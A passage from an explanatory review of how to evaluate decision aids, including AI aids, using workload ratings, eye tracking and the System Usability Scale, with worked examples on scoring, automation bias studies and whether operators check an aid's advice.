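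Physical measures don't agree with one another very well either. In an earlier study by Matthews and others, ratings and measures from five types of sensor were largely independent. Hancock and Matthews (2018) call it an association when two measures change together, an insensitivity when one changes and the other doesn't, and a dissociation when they move in opposite directions. If the difference in pupil size was real, the refinery result would be an insensitivity of the NASA-TLX.

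Perceived success is another possible explanation. Matthews and colleagues list ten comparisons between NASA-TLX ratings and performance on demanding tasks. Higher overall workload ratings went with significantly worse performance in only four, while people's ratings of their own performance matched their results in seven. People often know how well they did, and this probably affects how they remember the work. An aid that helps operators succeed might lower their workload ratings even if they worked just as hard.

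Better instruments would remove some of the disagreement, but Matthews and colleagues doubt they would remove all of it, because a person's experience of a task and their body's response are different things. They see somewhat better agreement when researchers follow the same person across several conditions instead of comparing different people, which is a good reason to have each participant work both with and without the aid.

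### Classifiers that predict workload

Many recent studies combine several eye measures in a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new recordings into categories such as low and high workload. A reliable classifier could detect when a control room operator is overloaded without anyone having to ask. Most of these studies report high scores, but they depend heavily on where the labels came from and whom the researchers tested.

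In *Predicting Air Traffic Controller Workload from Eye-Tracking Data with Machine Learning*, Lemetti, Meyer and colleagues tracked the eyes of 18 licensed controllers in a realistic simulator. Every three minutes, the controllers rated their workload aloud on a ten-point scale. They rarely gave ratings above 4, so the researchers counted 4 or more as high. The best classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.870 for telling high workload from the rest. F1 combines the share of the classifier's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

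However, Lemetti and colleagues shuffled the three-minute periods from all controllers before dividing them into training and test data, so the classifier could be trained and tested on different parts of the same controller's session. It classified each period by finding the most similar training examples, which may often have come from the same person. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and suggest testing on new people.

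Pogliano and colleagues tested their classifier on people whose data had not been used to train it. They recorded 28 volunteers doing several computer tasks at once. The average F1 score was 0.77 across rest and three levels of workload, but only 0.62 for high workload. The classifier missed 44% of the high-workload cases, which are the most important to detect in a control room. The test group was about 20% of the volunteers, so these figures come from only five or six people.

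The two studies also relied on different signals. Pupil size was among the most useful measures for the controllers, but none of the ten measures in Pogliano and colleagues' classifier involved it. This is not evidence that either program has found a general sign of workload.

*Eye-Based Cognitive Overload Prediction in Human-Machine Interaction via Machine Learning*, by Trigka, Dritsas and Mylonas, reports the most impressive-looking result, 90% accuracy in detecting overload in nine people who were adjusting the settings of a simulated printing system. It is also the least informative result, because the overload labels came from the eye data. The study labelled recordings as overloaded or normal according to the length of fixations and the size of saccades, then gave the classifier those same two measures as inputs. The accuracy shows that the classifier could recover the labelling rule,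 but it doesn't show that anyone was overloaded.

Training a classifier on people's ratings is also circular, though less so. Lemetti and colleagues present eye tracking as a way around the bias in self-reports, yet they trained their classifier to reproduce self-reports. If controllers understate their workload to look competent, a classifier that matches their ratings perfectly will underestimate it too. The classifier is still useful for estimating how people would rate their workload without interrupting them, but its agreement with the ratings is not evidence that the ratings are right.

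Using task difficulty as the label avoids this problem but creates another for decision aids. An aid may reduce the operator's effort while the traffic or the fault stays the same, and a classifier trained on difficulty would treat the aided and unaided cases as equal. A classifier trained without the aid may also mistake the new display's effect on gaze and pupil size for a change in workload. A better test would use new people and the aided display, and check whether the classifier's warnings come before missed alarms or slow responses.

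## The System Usability Scale

Researchers often use the ten statements of the System Usability Scale (SUS) to measure how easy people found an aid to use, whereas pupil size and NASA-TLX ratings concern how hard they worked.

John Brooke developed the SUS in the mid-1980s at the computer company Digital Equipment Corporation, where he tested email and word-processing software. As Brooke recalls in *SUS* (2013), each customer had less than half an hour in his laboratory, so the questionnaire had to be short. He started with 50 statements and had 20 colleagues use them to rate two programs, one very easy to use and one almost impossible. He kept ten statements that drew the most extreme answers and correlated strongly with one another. In 1986 he began sharing the questionnaire with colleagues, who could pass it on freely.

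### The statements and the score

People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are positive and the even-numbered ones are negative. An odd statement earns the rating minus 1, and an even statement earns 5 minus the rating, so each contributes 0 to 4 points. The researcher adds up the points and multiplies the total by 2.5. Here is one operator's questionnaire, with the statements in paraphrase:

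| Statement | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use this system often | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 2. It is more complicated than it needs to be | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 4. I would need technical help to use it | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
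| 8. It is awkward to use | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 10. I had to learn a lot before I could start | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Total | | 32 |

The score is 32 × 2.5 = 80.

Brooke alternated positive and negative statements to make people read each one. Someone who marks 5 for every statement scores only 50. But Lewis (2018) explains in *The System Usability Scale*, a review of the research, that the alternation also causes errors. He and Jeff Sauro estimated that respondents made mistakes on about 17% of the questionnaires in one survey, and found that researchers had misscored three of 27 other data sets. A researcher who forgot to reverse the even statements in the table would get 50 instead of 80. A version with ten positive statements gave similar average scores, and Lewis suggests it for anyone who isn't already committed to the original.

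The first statement doesn't suit some decision aids, since no one wants to use an aid for tank failures often. Lewis reports that dropping any one statement changes the average score by less than a point, provided researchers multiply the total by 100/36 instead of 2.5. Without the first statement, this operator would score 29 × 100/36, or about 80.6.

### What a score of 80 means

Brooke chose a range of 0 to 100 instead of 10 to 50 because managers would grasp it more quickly. He calls this a marketing strategy. A score of 80 does not mean that 80% of users were satisfied, or that the aid was right 80% of the time.

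A SUS score is interpreted by comparing it with scores from other studies. Sauro found an average score of 68 across 446 studies, and he and Lewis converted the distribution into grades. An average of 80 earns an A−, at about the 85th to 89th percentile. A score of 70 is close to the middle of the distribution, although it may sound like a comfortable pass.

These percentiles apply to study averages, and individual scores vary much more. *Determining What Individual SUS Scores Mean* (Bangor, Kortum and Miller, 2009) describes a collection in which 18% of individual questionnaires scored below 50, but fewer than 5% of studies averaged below 50. A score of 80 from one operator is therefore weak evidence of an aid's rank.

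Bangor and colleagues also asked 964 people to choose an adjective for the product they had just rated. The average SUS score was 71.4 among people who chose "good" and 85.5 among those who chose "excellent", so 80 falls between the two. The average for "OK" was only 50.9, well below a typical product, yet some project teams took "OK" to mean that nothing needed fixing. Grading systems also differ. Bangor and colleagues had earlier proposed ordinary school grades, under which 80 is a B and an average score of 68 is a D.

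The type of product matters too. Lewis cites average scores of 56.5 for Excel and 92.7 for Google search, and a control room aid with alarms and procedures probably has more in common with Excel. Many evaluations only compare their result with a benchmark such as 68. For example, *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026) reports that most participants gave an AI analysis tool scores well above the benchmark. This shows people liked the tool more than they like the average product, but comparing it with another way of doing the same analysis would be more useful.

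### Reliability and small samples

The HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025) notes that Brooke's original publication reported no test of reliability or validity. Later researchers did much of this testing. The usual measure of reliability is coefficient alpha, which shows how consistently people answer the different statements and normally ranges from 0 to 1. Lewis found values from 0.83 to 0.97 for the English version, with an average of about 0.91.

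Alpha can be very low when everyone gives similar ratings. In *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care*, a 2025 pilot study, it was only 0.44 because nearly all the patients gave the best possible ratings. Alpha depends on differences between people, so the low value came from the lack of variation, not from careless answers. When everyone gives top marks, the questionnaire also can't show whether the next version of the platform is better.

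Lewis and Sauro now recommend reporting only the total SUS score, without separate "learnability" and "usability" scores. Researchers began reporting the two scores after analyses of several data sets in 2009 grouped statements 4 and 10, about needing help and having to learn a lot, separately from the other eight. Most later studies did not find the same grouping. When Lewis and Sauro analysed 9,156 questionnaires, the statements split into positive and negative ones. They recommend using only the total because this split probably reflects the wording.

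Brooke says 8 to 12 users are enough for a fairly confident assessment. The evidence is an experiment by Tullis and Stetson in which 123 people rated two websites and clearly preferred one. The researchers then drew small random samples from the data. The full group's significant preference also appeared in 75% of the samples of 8 people and in all of the samples of 12.

Identifying the more usable of two websites is easier than measuring one aid's usability precisely. *TeleGlaukos*, a 2026 pilot of a platform for monitoring glaucoma patients remotely, reports an average score of 79.43 from 22 people. The 95% confidence interval runs from 71 to 87, or from a C+ to an A+ on Sauro and Lewis's scale. With 12 people and the same spread of scores, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way. A team with a dozen operators could detect a large difference between two layouts, but a score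 5 points above the benchmark would be within that margin.

### A pleasant aid that gives bad advice

Before he worked on office software, Brooke studied displays that helped industrial operators find faults and systems that helped doctors make decisions. In that work he mainly measured whether people reached the right conclusion with little effort and few mistakes, and their opinions were not a major factor. He needed the SUS for office software because a reputation for being hard to use raised support costs and put buyers off. Researchers who rely on the SUS to judge a decision aid are therefore using it on the kind of system for which Brooke treated opinions as secondary.

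Suppose two versions of the suggestion box in the formaldehyde plant look identical, and both are simple, consistent and quick to learn. One recommends the correct nitrogen flow of 5.6 cubic metres an hour, but a fault makes the other recommend 2.6. An operator who doesn't notice the fault has no reason to rate any of the ten statements differently, so both versions could score 80. The faulty version could also score higher than a correct aid with a clumsy menu.

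People often rate a decision aid before they learn whether it was right, although they might rate a faulty one lower after seeing it fail. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, two forensic specialists reviewed cases with an AI recommendation and completed the SUS before seeing what a medical board had recommended. This order keeps the board's answer from influencing the ratings, but it also means that an error the specialists missed could not lower the score.

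Statement 9, about confidence, may not show whether the advice is right, because confidence can be misplaced. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* tested an AI aid with experienced and inexperienced clinicians. The clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the aid was right and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong. They tended to feel more confident with the aid, but their confidence did not follow the aid's accuracy.

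Lewis lists correlations of 0.22 to 0.50 between SUS scores and the number of tasks people completed, so the score accounts for roughly 5% to 25% of the variation in completion. Bangor and colleagues mention people who failed the tasks but still rated the product well. The essay *Is the Report of the Death of the Construct of Usability* warns against relying on such anecdotes, because people remember odd cases more easily than ordinary ones. That is fair for websites, where users usually know when a purchase has failed, but it may be less fair for decision aids, because someone who accepts a wrong diagnosis may believe that they completed the task.

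Good usability may discourage checking. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluated an AI system for reviewing scientific literature that makes users stop at checkpoints. People gave it good usability ratings, and 22 of 63 also reported high trust in its summaries without further checking. The study can't show that the pleasant interface caused this trust, but it cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which features that made people think before accepting advice reduced over-reliance and also got less favourable ratings. A team that always keeps the version with the highest SUS score could therefore remove features that help people catch errors.

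### Additions for AI systems

Recent proposals mostly add other measures to the SUS. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a framework for AI tools that help people find a home, keeps the SUS so that scores can be compared with the average of 68, and adds questions about trust, such as whether users understand why the AI recommended something. It also counts how often people accept recommendations, but this can reveal over-reliance, as intended, only if researchers also know which recommendations were good.

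Shan, Chen and Li (2025) object in *A Comprehensive and Quantitative Framework of User Experience Evaluation in GenAI Software* that the SUS does not measure the relevance and diversity of generative AI output. Relevance clearly matters for a decision aid. Diversity matters for a tool that suggests pictures, but an operator dealing with falling tank pressure wants one correct instruction.

Other researchers have developed questionnaires on narrower topics. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) presents one on how predictable a system seems. Its developers say no validated scale had measured this before. This could be useful for decision aids, because an operator who knows when an aid tends to fail can check it at those times. In *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach measure how transparent people find a technology and how much transparency they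 need. Both questionnaires record impressions, and an aid can seem predictable just because the person rating it has never seen it fail.

### Twenty-four drone pilots

Some studies combine the SUS with workload ratings and eye tracking. In *Assessing Mental Workload and Interface Usability in Military Pilots*, Russo, Sarmento and colleagues had 24 military pilots fly simulated drone missions for 30 minutes while wearing eye-tracking glasses. The pilots then filled in the NASA-TLX and the SUS.

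The 12 experienced pilots gave the interface an average SUS score of 61.42, and the 12 inexperienced pilots gave it 53.25, a statistically significant difference. Both averages are in the D range on Sauro and Lewis's scale. Experienced pilots also blinked less, 12 times a minute compared with 15. The difference in SUS scores is believable, since Lewis reports that ratings often depend on how much people have used a system. If more experienced operators test the aided version, evaluators could mistake the effect of familiarity for a better design.

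Russo and colleagues also report that higher NASA-TLX scores went with wider pupils and more blinking, and that higher SUS scores went with narrower pupils and less blinking. They show the sizes of these correlations only in a colour-coded chart. Their regression, which predicts pupil size from workload ratings, implies a correlation of about 0.93, which would be extraordinarily high given that such measures usually correlate weakly.

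The published numbers don't support the claim that the three measures agree. One test behind it compares the average NASA-TLX score (72.5 points) with the average pupil diameter (2.95 mm), but a difference between these averages doesn't show whether the two measures rise together. The regression gives an increase of 0.025 mm in pupil size per point of workload, which, with the reported spread of both measures, would require a correlation of 1.10. No correlation can exceed 1, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The paper also describes no control for screen brightness, which affects pupil size. The study is still a reasonable example of how to collect the three measures together.

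### Gaze as a sign of usability

Gaze might reveal usability problems that a questionnaire can't locate. Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues (2024), in *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, tested this idea with 22 dentists looking for tooth decay in X-rays. Each dentist viewed 20 images and, for ten of them, could switch on an AI that coloured suspicious areas and listed its findings in a panel beside the X-ray.

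| Median per image | AI available | No AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 109 s | 87 s |
| Time looking at the X-ray | 54.4 s | 49.1 s |
| Time looking at the rest of the interface | 5.5 s | 2.3 s |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. Dentists also looked back and forth between the X-ray and the list of findings much more when the AI was available, with 912 moves from the list to the X-ray, compared with 131 when it wasn't. On average, they switched the AI on 44% of the way through and kept it on for about a quarter of the time. Castner and colleagues think the dentists first inspected the image themselves and then used the AI as a second reviewer.

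The researchers treat the extra looking as a possible usability problem because it interrupts an expert's practised search and could add up to delays and fatigue. But the panel was blank without the AI, so dentists were almost certain to look at it more once it showed findings. They would also look back and forth between the list and the X-ray to check the AI. An earlier report on the same trial found that dentists detected more decay with the AI without becoming worse at recognising healthy teeth, so the interruptions may have been worthwhile.

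The 131 moves from a blank list are odd. One possible cause is the 3-degree margin the researchers added around each area of interest, which is nearly 4 cm at the dentists' viewing distance. Where two areas overlapped, the researchers counted a fixation in both, so looks at the edge of the X-ray could have counted as looks at the list.

The dentists in Castner and colleagues' study did not fill in the SUS, but the researchers recommend a usability questionnaire for follow-up studies. They also suggest moving the AI switch and the findings closer to the X-ray to shorten the eye movements between them. The SUS could not have revealed the need for that change, because its statements aren't about particular parts of a screen, but it could show whether dentists find the new layout easier to use.

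## Using gaze to tell whether people check the aid

The dentists in Castner and colleagues' study often looked back and forth between the AI's findings and the X-ray. Some of those looks were probably checks, but counting eye movements can't show how many. To measure checking, researchers identify which information would confirm or contradict the aid's advice, then see whether the person looked at it before accepting the advice.

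### Scoring a check

In the formaldehyde plant, a researcher could score whether an operator checked the suggestion box's advice about the nitrogen valve as follows:

1. List the information needed to verify the recommendation. Here it might be the nitrogen flow, the tank pressure and the matching step in the procedure.
2. Draw an AOI around each item.
3. Choose the period that counts, for example from the alarm until the operator accepts or rejects the suggestion.
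4. Choose how long gaze must stay on an item to count as a look, such as 200 milliseconds.
5. Calculate the share of the listed items that the operator looked at in that period.

An operator who looks at the pressure and the procedure but not the nitrogen flow scores two out of three, or 67%.

A gaze-based score of checking depends most on the list of information people are expected to look at. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) separates the information necessary to be sure the aid is right from information that is merely relevant. Participants looked at less of the relevant information as a session went on but kept looking at nearly all of the necessary information. A score based on everything relevant would have made them seem increasingly careless, when they had mostly learned which readings they could skip.

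The period over which looks are counted also matters. An operator who read the tank pressure just before the suggestion appeared has no reason to read it again, so starting the count at the suggestion would miss that check. If the tracker lost track of the operator's eyes for several seconds before the operator accepted the suggestion, the researcher should record the check as unknown, not absent.

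Checking is harder to score when the aid points at the evidence. In colonoscopy, some software marks suspected growths on the live video, so the doctor sees the advice and the evidence in the same place. *Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy* (2026) reports that false prompts drew the doctor's gaze in 533 of 817 cases (65%) in the prospective part of the study. A prompt typically lasted 267 milliseconds, but it typically held attention for 1,100 milliseconds in cases where it drew gaze and the recording captured the full recovery. Some of those looks may have been careful inspections, but a flashing box attracts the eyes whether or not the doctor is checking it. For aids like this, a look at the marked spot is weak evidence of a check. It would be more informative to see whether doctors also search the places the software left unmarked.

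### Eight wrong acceptances

Suppose 20 operators each receive one wrong recommendation from the aid. Twelve look at the raw data, which contradict the aid, and reject the recommendation. The other 8 accept it, 3 after looking at the raw data and 5 without looking.

| | Looked at the raw data | Did not look | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the wrong recommendation | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Rejected it | 12 | 0 | 12 |
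| Total | 15 | 5 | 20 |

A study that recorded only answers would show that 40% of the operators followed wrong advice. Gaze data also shows that a quarter of all the operators didn't look, and that a fifth of those who did look still gave the wrong answer.

The 5 who didn't look could have noticed the contradiction only from memory or by luck, so clearer numbers on the pressure display wouldn't have helped them. They might have looked if the reading had been next to the suggestion, if they had seen the aid fail in training, or if they had been less busy. The 3 who looked were already doing what those changes would encourage. They may have misread the number, failed to take it in, or noticed the conflict and decided that the aid was more likely to be right. Showing the normal range beside the reading might help with the first two problems, and training on when the aid tends to be wrong might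 help with the third.

The table also gives a rough idea of what each remedy could achieve. If the 5 people who didn't look had looked, and had caught the error as often as the others did (12 times out of 15), 4 of them would have rejected the advice, and wrong acceptances would have fallen from 8 to 4. If those 5 still hadn't looked but everyone who did look had understood what they saw, wrong acceptances would have fallen to 5. The first estimate is probably optimistic, because people who look only because the software makes them may take in less than people who choose to look.

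The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, which supports making it easier to act on doubts. The extra effort was in fixing errors rather than finding them, but an operator who expects a correction to be tedious also has less reason to look for errors.

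### How much checking is enough

The 5 operators who didn't look were not necessarily complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that operators are complacent only if they look less often than the best possible strategy requires. People have other things to watch, so an operator who rarely checks a reliable source may be dividing their attention sensibly. Missing a fault doesn't prove complacency either, since even someone following the best strategy will miss some faults that come and go between looks.

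The best rate of looking depends first on how quickly the source changes. Under the sampling theorem from signal processing, an operator has to sample a reading at least twice during its fastest cycle to follow it. If the tank pressure takes at least four minutes to rise and fall, the operator needs to look about every two minutes, and far less often if it drifts over hours.

Operators usually don't need to follow every movement, however. They need to notice trouble before it becomes expensive, so the cost of a miss matters as well. A simple model balances that cost against the cost of looking. If faults begin at random times, an operator who looks every T minutes finds a fault T ÷ 2 minutes late on average. The best interval is then:

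T = √(2 × cost of one look ÷ (faults per minute × cost of each minute's delay))

Suppose a look takes 5 seconds away from other work, a fault occurs once every 10 hours (600 minutes), and each minute of delay adds 100 seconds of repair work. The best interval between looks is then T = √(2 × 5 ÷ (100 ÷ 600)) = √60, or about 7.7 minutes, so an operator who looks every 15 minutes is looking too rarely. If faults occur only once every 40 hours, the best interval doubles to about 15.5 minutes, and the same operator is looking often enough. Even at the best interval in the first case, an operator would miss about three-quarters of the faults that lasted only two minutes.

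For advice that arrives one recommendation at a time, the question is whether a check is worth its cost:

check if: chance the advice is wrong × chance a check reveals it × cost of accepting it > cost of checking

If 1 recommendation in 50 is wrong, a check reveals 80% of the errors, and accepting a wrong recommendation wastes 30 minutes, each check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 1,800 seconds, or about 29 seconds. The check is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. When accepting bad advice could make a tank implode, almost any check is worthwhile.

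Such a calculation depends on numbers that nobody knows for a new aid, especially how often it will be wrong. The result also depends on the model. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-task Environments* calculates how efficient people's looking patterns are in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated. In this model, the best pattern is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas in the formula above, rarer faults justify fewer looks. When the model was applied to earlier data, people with highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time, which is the opposite of what growing complacency should cause.

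Researchers can partly avoid the problem by telling participants to check every recommendation. Skipping a check then breaks the instructions, whether or not the check was worth making. This standard is clear, but it measures obedience as well as judgement, and operators in a real control room may have good reasons to skip some checks.

### Looking without taking it in

Researchers originally studied complacency in people who monitor automatic systems and automation bias in people who receive advice. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both sets of studies and argued that they mostly describe the same problem, a withdrawal of attention from the automated part of the work. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. If they are right, most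 people who follow wrong advice do so because they haven't properly attended to the evidence, not because they weighed it badly.

Manzey and colleagues tested this with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an aid named the cause, and the participant could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, then appeared for 10 seconds, so the researchers recorded checks from mouse clicks, without an eye tracker. Participants also had to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random.

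The first experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group had no aid, and the other three had aids that gave the same diagnoses. One aid gave only the diagnosis, one also listed the actions to take, and one carried out the actions once the participant had confirmed. The aid was right 18 times in a row and then wrong once. In training, the researchers had told participants that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it.

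When the aid was wrong, 18 of the 42 people using one followed it. Without an aid, 13 of 14 people diagnosed the same fault correctly. Only 7 of the 18 who followed the aid had skipped necessary information. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

People who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because something didn't fit. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues thought this second group still checked the readings routinely but had stopped paying attention to what they showed.

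Average NASA-TLX scores fell most in the group whose aid carried out the repairs. On the most complicated faults, that group also completed fewer of the steps needed to verify the diagnosis, mostly skipping tests that would have distinguished between two similar faults. Workload may therefore have fallen partly because participants skipped work they should still have been doing, although the aid had also legitimately taken over some of their work.

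A second experiment, with 88 students, looked more closely at the people who checked and still went wrong. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and the researchers asked what the participant had looked at and what it had shown. Eleven people accepted the wrong diagnosis:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of the four said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was actually much lower.
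- One had opened them all, remembered the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

This is the best evidence that a completed check can fail because people don't take in what they look at, but it comes from only four people, and the questions tested memory. Someone might have read the low flow correctly, dismissed it, and then remembered the value that the diagnosis led them to expect. Of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, all but 4 could recall everything they had checked, but noticing a contradiction also makes it easier to remember.

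An eye tracker would have improved these experiments by showing whether participants looked at the readings they opened. A click shows that a reading was on the screen, but the participant may have been looking at the carbon dioxide box while the reading was open. Gaze data could distinguish people who opened a reading and never looked at it from people who looked at it without taking it in. An ordinary display keeps all the readings visible, so there are no clicks to count and gaze is the only direct record of a check.

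### Practising with an aid that fails

At the beginning of the session, 44 of the 88 students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis. Only 2 of them accepted its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Only 11 students made this error, so a few people acting differently would have removed most of the gap. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) had already reported the same experiment in *Misuse of automation*, so the two papers do not provide separate evidence.

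Records of what people checked support the result. In the groups that worked with the aid for two hours, people who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings when the aid was right, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. Their response times to the aid did not differ significantly, so measuring speed alone would not have revealed the effect.

Trust ratings dropped sharply after the early failure and slowly recovered as the aid kept making correct diagnoses, while the amount of checking stayed high. Asking people how much they trust an aid is therefore not a reliable way to find out whether they still check it.

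Manzey and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment with 24 people, in which Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some participants experience rare failures of the aid during training. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly. Overall, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not checked it properly.

The kind of failure people experience in training also matters. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained another 24 people on a system that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced the system missing faults during training, and the rest were only told that it might fail. Those who experienced the misses monitored for faults more carefully and missed fewer, but they didn't check the diagnoses more or accept fewer wrong ones. According to Manzey and colleagues, 75% of participants in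 this experiment followed a wrong diagnosis. A team that wants operators to question a suggestion box should therefore let them see it make bad suggestions in training, not just fail to make one.

### What pilots look at in the cockpit

These experiments used students who had trained for a day or two. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens recorded the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour flight in a full simulator. The flight included several events that tested how well the pilots kept track of the automation. An autopilot can work in different modes, such as holding an altitude or climbing to a new one, and small labels on the display show which mode is active. After selecting a mode, a pilot should look at the label to confirm that the autopilot has accepted it.

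The pilots looked at basic flight information much more than at the labels. They often failed to confirm modes they had selected and missed changes the automation made on its own. In these cases, they were like the 5 operators who didn't look. In other cases, pilots looked at the label but didn't work out what it meant for the aircraft, like some of the 3 operators who looked and still accepted. The researchers blamed poor displays and gaps in the pilots' understanding of the more complicated modes, and more reminders to look wouldn't help with either problem.

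*Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, a paper on pilots, cites this study as a reason not to rely on gaze alone. It recommends also using other evidence, such as what pilots report and how they use the controls. For example, a pilot who looks at a label and then corrects the mode has almost certainly understood the label.

### Pathologists and a suggested percentage

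Researchers often try to infer reliance from answers alone. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. But in 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, an expert whose own answer had been right changed to a wrong one after wrong advice. The time limit did not make these reversals more common, but the wrong answers were further from the truth when time was short. Because the 7% is a share of all the aided estimates, including those for which the AI was right, the chance that an expert will follow wrong advice must be higher.

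The study also measured how far the AI's number pulled the experts towards it. One common measure, which Rosbach and colleagues describe, is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

An expert who says 40% alone, sees the AI's 70% and then says 55% gives the advice a weight of (55 − 40) ÷ (70 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Using a related statistical model, the researchers found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate, and that its influence grew under time pressure. They call this anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number that one has already seen. But they note that a weight of about 0.5 can be sensible when the advice is independent and well meant. A moderate shift towards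 the AI's estimate is therefore not by itself evidence of over-reliance.

Answers alone also can't show how an expert got from 40 to 55. One expert may have inspected the image again, found tumour cells they had missed and revised the estimate. Another may have chosen a number between their first estimate and the AI's without looking closely. A third may have given a different answer only because people's answers vary when they repeat a difficult estimate after two weeks. Experts made every aided estimate in the second round, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI from this inconsistency.

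Gaze would have distinguished the first two experts. The best measure would be coverage of the image, calculated separately for before and after the expert first looked at the AI's number. An expert who covers half the image, reads the number and answers within a second has not used the image to check it. Gaze could also have helped explain the effect of time pressure. If experts covered less of the image when they were rushed, they had less evidence of their own and needed the number more. If they covered just as much, they gave the AI more weight despite looking at the same evidence. The first result would be a reason to allow more time, and the second a reason to show the AI's number only after the expert has made an estimate.

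### Predicting reliance from gaze

Researchers now also try to predict from a person's gaze, during the task, whether they are relying too much on an AI. The system could then prompt the person to look again before accepting bad advice. Cao and Huang (2022) proposed using gaze because questionnaires measure reliance only afterwards, and measuring heart rate or brain activity requires special equipment.

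One early measure was how long people looked at the AI's suggestion. This is convenient, but a long look can mean more than one thing. Cao, Ke and colleagues (2023) compared looking time with how often people agreed with the AI and how much they felt they relied on it. The AI's performance affected the three measures differently, so they can't all measure the same thing. A study that reports "reliance" needs to specify which one it used.

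Looking at the evidence is a better sign that someone is checking the aid than looking at its advice. *RelEYEance* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked people's eyes as they monitored drones with an AI that suggested alarms. Gaze patterns related to verifying the alarms distinguished over-reliance, under-reliance and appropriate reliance. In a second user study, the researchers found that their model could reliably detect both over- and under-reliance during the task. Drone monitoring suits this method because the evidence for an alarm is on the screen in a known place. The method would be much harder to apply to an AI that answers from general knowledge, with nothing on the screen to check.

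Predicting what a person thinks of the advice is harder. In *Do You (Dis)agree With Me?*, Selim, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people images with captions, some of them deliberately wrong, and told them that an AI had written the captions. They then tried to predict from gaze whether a person disagreed with a caption. Models trained for each person reached a balanced accuracy of 0.684, while general models reached only 0.570. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for agreement and disagreement, so guessing gives 0.5. Adding facial expressions from a webcam didn't help.

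Even a model with the better accuracy, 68.4%, would make a poor warning system. Suppose it has that accuracy both when a person agrees and when they disagree, and the person disagrees with 10 of 100 suggestions. The model would flag about 7 of those 10, but also about 28 of the 90 suggestions that the person accepts, so four out of five warnings would be wrong. Training a model for each person also requires examples in which that person has already said whether they agree.

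These scores are similar to those from other attempts to predict decisions from gaze. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026), people chose between two AI-generated images, and gaze predicted the choice with 68% accuracy. Gaze moved towards the chosen image about one second before the person responded. If decisions about advice work similarly, looks in the last second before someone accepts a suggestion may reflect a choice they have already made, and researchers could exclude those looks when judging whether the person checked the aid. People who were less confident also switched between the images more often. An operator who keeps looking back and forth between the aid and the graph may therefore be checking carefully or just unsure what to do.

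## Designing a comparison with and without the aid

Suppose a company is deciding whether to install a suggestion box like the one in the formaldehyde plant study. The company has control room operators deal with simulated faults, some with the box and some without, while an eye tracker records their gaze. This evaluation and its results are fictional, but real evaluations involve the same choices.

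### Stating the claims in advance

"Does the box help?" is too vague to test, because the box could speed operators up and still lead them into mistakes. Before collecting any data, the company writes down two claims:

1. When the suggestion is right, operators take the correct action sooner than they do without the box.
2. When the suggestion is wrong, operators take a wrong action at most 15 percentage points more often than they do on the same faults without the box.

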